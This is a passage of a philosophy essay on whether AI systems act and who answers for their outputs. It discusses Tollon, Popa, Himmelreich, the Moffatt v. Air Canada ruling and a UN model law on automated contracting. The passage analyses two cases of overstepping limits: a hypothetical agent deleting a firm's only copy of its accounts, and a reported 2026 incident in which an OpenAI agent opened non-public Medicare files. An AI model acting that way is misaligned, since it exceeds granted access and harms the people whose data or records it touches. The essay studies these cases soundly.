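Some philosophers want to apply the ascriptivist idea directly to AI. Tollon, in *Artificial Systems*, argues that agency isn't something "out there" in the world for us to discover. He thinks our interest in agency is in whether agents are responsible for their actions. So we should ask what reasons we have to care whether artificial systems are agents, and how these systems should fit into our lives, rather than look for metaphysical criteria. He thinks this approach also draws attention to the institutions and practices around a system, which we would miss by studying its hardware.

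Tollon is right that people often use the word "agent" for practical purposes, and that they can disagree about it without disagreeing about any fact. But practical reasons can conflict. A company that doesn't want to pay for its chatbot's errors has a practical reason to call the chatbot an agent, and its customers have a reason not to. Tollon could reply that the company's reason is a bad one. That seems true, but it is bad because of facts we had to discover about the chatbot: it has no money, can't be made to suffer a loss, and perhaps doesn't understand what it has told anyone.

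Tollon connects his proposal to the problem of responsibility gaps, which arise if an AI system causes harm and nobody can properly answer for it. In *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, Oimann and Tollon argue that this debate repeats an older one about what part attitudes such as resentment play in our idea of responsibility. A customer may feel angry with a chatbot that misled her. If responsibility depends on when such anger is appropriate, we need to decide whether it can be appropriate to be angry with a chatbot, and calling the chatbot an agent doesn't settle that.

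In *Human Goals are Constitutive of Agency in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, Popa argues that the gap appears only because people leave human goals out of their account of AI. On her view, an AI system may have minimal agency, since it can pursue a goal in changing conditions and set itself subgoals. But its overall goals come from the people who design and approve it, so it isn't morally responsible for what it does, and we should look to those people for responsibility.

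Popa's main example is software that monitors a patient's mental health. When what the patient has written is ambiguous, the software overestimates the risk of self-harm and recommends getting help. Explaining this requires the designers' reasons as well as a description of how the software works. They wanted to encourage people to seek help, and thought a false alarm was better than missing a real risk. Popa argues that if the software fails, responsibility lies with the designers and programmers, and perhaps with the doctors who judged it suitable for this patient.

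This is a sensible way to find the people who ought to explain themselves, but it is less successful at closing the gap. Andreas Matthias, who introduced the problem in 2004, imagined a rover on Mars that learns its own way of driving and falls into a hole because of what it has learnt. Popa answers that the fall defeats the purpose of exploring the planet, so effective design should allow for such accidents. She accepts that the designers might not foresee the first one. Her answer therefore covers what they should do next time, but Matthias asked who is responsible for this fall. The designers may well accept responsibility, as she expects, but people sometimes accept responsibility for things they couldn't have prevented.

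The origin of a goal also may not determine who acts on it. Children get many of their goals from their parents, but the children are still the ones who act on them. An AI system may differ from a child in having no ends of its own. That would be a reason not to blame the system, but it wouldn't show that the system didn't act, and Popa doesn't claim that it would.

### Acting through something else's movements

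If an AI system's output isn't its own action, it might be somebody else's. Himmelreich, in *Agency and Embodiment*, argues that people can act without moving their bodies. His example is Jim, who wants to break the window of an old garden shed. If Jim throws a stone through it, breaking the window is plainly his action. Suppose instead that Jim sits still and fires a ball-shooting machine through an interface that responds to his brain activity. Himmelreich argues as follows:

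1. Breaking the window is still an action, because changing the tool shouldn't make a difference.
2. Every action has an agent.
3. The agent must be Jim or the machine.
4. Agents have mental states, and the machine has none.
5. So Jim is the agent, although his body didn't move.

Someone might object that Jim moved when he set up the machine. Himmelreich replies that Jim could have set it up and then decided not to break the window, so setting it up and breaking the window are separate actions.

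Himmelreich then distinguishes several ways of acting without an ordinary bodily movement. In a *proxy action*, one party is the agent of something that another performs, as when a spokesperson delivers a president's statement. In an *extended action*, the agent performs the action herself but something else moves. Jim's action is one example, and perhaps a pilot's action in programming a drone to fly a patrol is another. In an *extended movement*, the thing that moves, such as an artificial arm, counts as part of the agent's body.

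Himmelreich doesn't discuss chatbots, but his categories fit some AI outputs well. If a user types "delete accounts.csv" and an AI agent deletes it, the deletion is the user's extended action, much as if she had dragged the file to the bin. If a shop's chatbot explains the refund policy, the explanation could be a proxy action of the shop, which would be a more precise way of saying that the chatbot speaks for its operator. This requires the shop to be an agent with something like a mind. Himmelreich leaves open whether groups have minds, though he argues that their lack of a body is no obstacle.

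The argument is less convincing when the user asks only for some free space and the agent picks which file to delete. Suppose a man asks a cleaner to make room in his study and she burns his letters. He started the process and may regret it, but he didn't burn the letters. Jim's case is persuasive because Jim settles whether and when to fire, leaving nothing for the machine to settle. An AI agent becomes more like the cleaner as it settles more for itself.

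Two of Himmelreich's premises are also much better supported in Jim's case than in the case of the deletion. A ball-shooting machine obviously has no mental states, but whether an AI agent has any is part of what we are trying to find out. And we know that the broken window resulted from an action because Jim meant to break it. If nobody meant to delete the firm's only copy of its accounts, we can't assume that the deletion was an action and then search for its agent. It may have been nobody's action, like the draught breaking Rosa's vase.

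### Model, copy, system or firm?

We have used "the chatbot" and "the AI agent" without saying exactly what they are. If somebody or something told the customer "You are due a refund of £40", there are at least four candidates for who or what it was.

The **trained model** is a very large collection of numbers that training has adjusted. It does nothing while stored on a disk, but when software runs it, it may serve thousands of customers at once. If the model is the agent, it may be telling one customer that she has 30 days to return a kettle while telling another that he has 14.

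**One running copy.** We could treat the copy running in each conversation as a separate agent. That removes the contradiction, because each copy deals with one customer and has its own record of their exchange. But this agent lasts only as long as the conversation, so if the customer complains a week later, the agent that misled her no longer exists. Calling it a copy is also slightly misleading, since a provider may process one message on one computer and the next on another, with the text of the conversation linking them.

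**The model with its tools.** Frankfurt's account favours this candidate, because only the model together with the software that runs it can notice a mistake and correct it. It is also the smallest unit with much of what Dung calls efficacy, because the model alone can't send money or delete anything. But it is hard to say where this unit ends. The shop's instructions to the chatbot seem to be part of it, and perhaps the chatbot's stored memories are too, but it is less clear whether the shop's customer database is.

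**The firm.** The shop still exists a week later, has a reputation and a bank account, and can change its policy. But nobody who works there knew about this customer or chose the sentence she read.

Which candidate we choose matters. Suppose the shop replaces the model overnight with one from another developer but keeps the same instructions, tools and records, and the customers notice nothing. If the trained model was the agent, the customers are now dealing with a different one. If the shop was the agent, nothing important has changed. If the agent was the model with its tools, we have to decide whether a system is still the same one after its largest part is replaced.

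We rarely face this problem with people, but a human action sometimes has more than one agent. When a clerk tells a customer about a refund, the shop tells her too. The clerk's mouth makes the sounds but doesn't tell her anything, because it has no aims and controls nothing on its own. Of the four candidates, the trained model on a disk is like the mouth in that it controls nothing until something runs it. The running system and the firm could both be agents of the same output, as the clerk and the shop are.

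Whether the running system, the firm, or both are agents depends on the account of action. If an agent must guide its behaviour as it happens, the running system is a better candidate than the firm, which learns of most conversations later or not at all. If telling someone something means taking on a commitment, the firm is a much better candidate. The choice isn't arbitrary, but "Did the AI do it?" has no clear answer until we say which thing "the AI" refers to and what we are asking about it.

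### Who acted and who pays

Courts usually avoid these questions. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small claims tribunal in British Columbia considered the case of Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died and who had asked the chatbot on the airline's website about bereavement fares. According to the chatbot, a passenger who had already travelled could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but according to a page linked in the same answer, the airline would not reduce a fare after the journey. Moffatt bought full-price tickets, flew, applied for the reduction, and was turned down.

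The airline argued, in effect, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal found this remarkable. It held that the chatbot was just part of the airline's website, and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site, whether it came from a fixed page or a chatbot. It also found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make sure the chatbot was accurate, and ordered it to pay about 650 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees.

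The airline's liability is no evidence of whether the chatbot's answer was the chatbot's action or the airline's, because the airline would be liable whether or not the chatbot had done anything. The tribunal would have reached the same result if the airline had printed the error on a fixed page, and nobody thinks that a page acts. The airline itself failed to check what its chatbot told people.

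In many other legal cases, the person who pays isn't the one who acted. An employer may have to pay when its delivery driver carelessly hits a cyclist, and a farmer may have to pay when his cattle trample a garden. In Feinberg's terms, the employer and the farmer are liable for the harm, even though they didn't do it and may not be at fault.

These cases differ in one way that matters for AI. A court normally has to find that a driver was careless, and so that the driver did something, before it makes the employer pay for that carelessness. If a court made a company pay for its chatbot's negligence rather than the company's own, it would be treating the chatbot as something that acts, though perhaps only as a useful fiction. The tribunal in Moffatt's case didn't go that far, because it relied on the airline's own lack of care.

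The Model Law on Automated Contracting (2024), a United Nations text that countries can adopt as legislation, deals with a related problem in contracts that computer systems make or carry out without a person reviewing each step. The parties can agree in advance whose act a system's output will be. If they haven't, the output counts as the act of whoever uses the system to make or carry out contracts, even if the result was unexpected. So if a shop's purchasing software orders 1,000 kettles, the order is the shop's. But the supplier may be unable to rely on the order if the shop couldn't reasonably have expected it and the supplier knew or should have known this.

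The model law calls these outputs "actions" by automated systems, but treats them as the user's for the purposes of the contract. This requires only a rule of the form "X counts as Y", not a theory of action. The rule that a chess program's output counts as White's move has the same form. Such a rule can make it true that the shop has ordered the kettles, but not that anybody meant to order them.

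A more recent case is harder to treat in this way. In June 2026 an AI agent belonging to OpenAI opened non-public files on a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and in October the company answered for this at a parliamentary hearing. The tribunal in Moffatt's case could compare a chatbot's answer with a fixed page because either can give a passenger false information, but a page can't open a file. Opening a file also doesn't depend, as ordering kettles does, on a rule that counts something else as doing it. The company would have had to answer whether the agent opened the files as part of a plan, by an unlucky draw, or through a fault in the surrounding software, so deciding that the company must answer doesn't settle what kind of event this was.

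Gardner's idea of basic responsibility helps separate two things that a company might explain at such a hearing. The first is why it ran the agent and what precautions it took. These were its own decisions, and it can try to justify or excuse them. The second is why the agent opened the files. If the company says that the agent was looking for something it needed for its task, it is citing an aim, as we do when we explain why a cat went round to the window. If it says that a software fault produced the command, it is explaining the event as a doctor explains a knee jerk. Only the explanation that cites an aim, if true, would give us a reason to think that the agent acted, but the company's liability might be the same under both.
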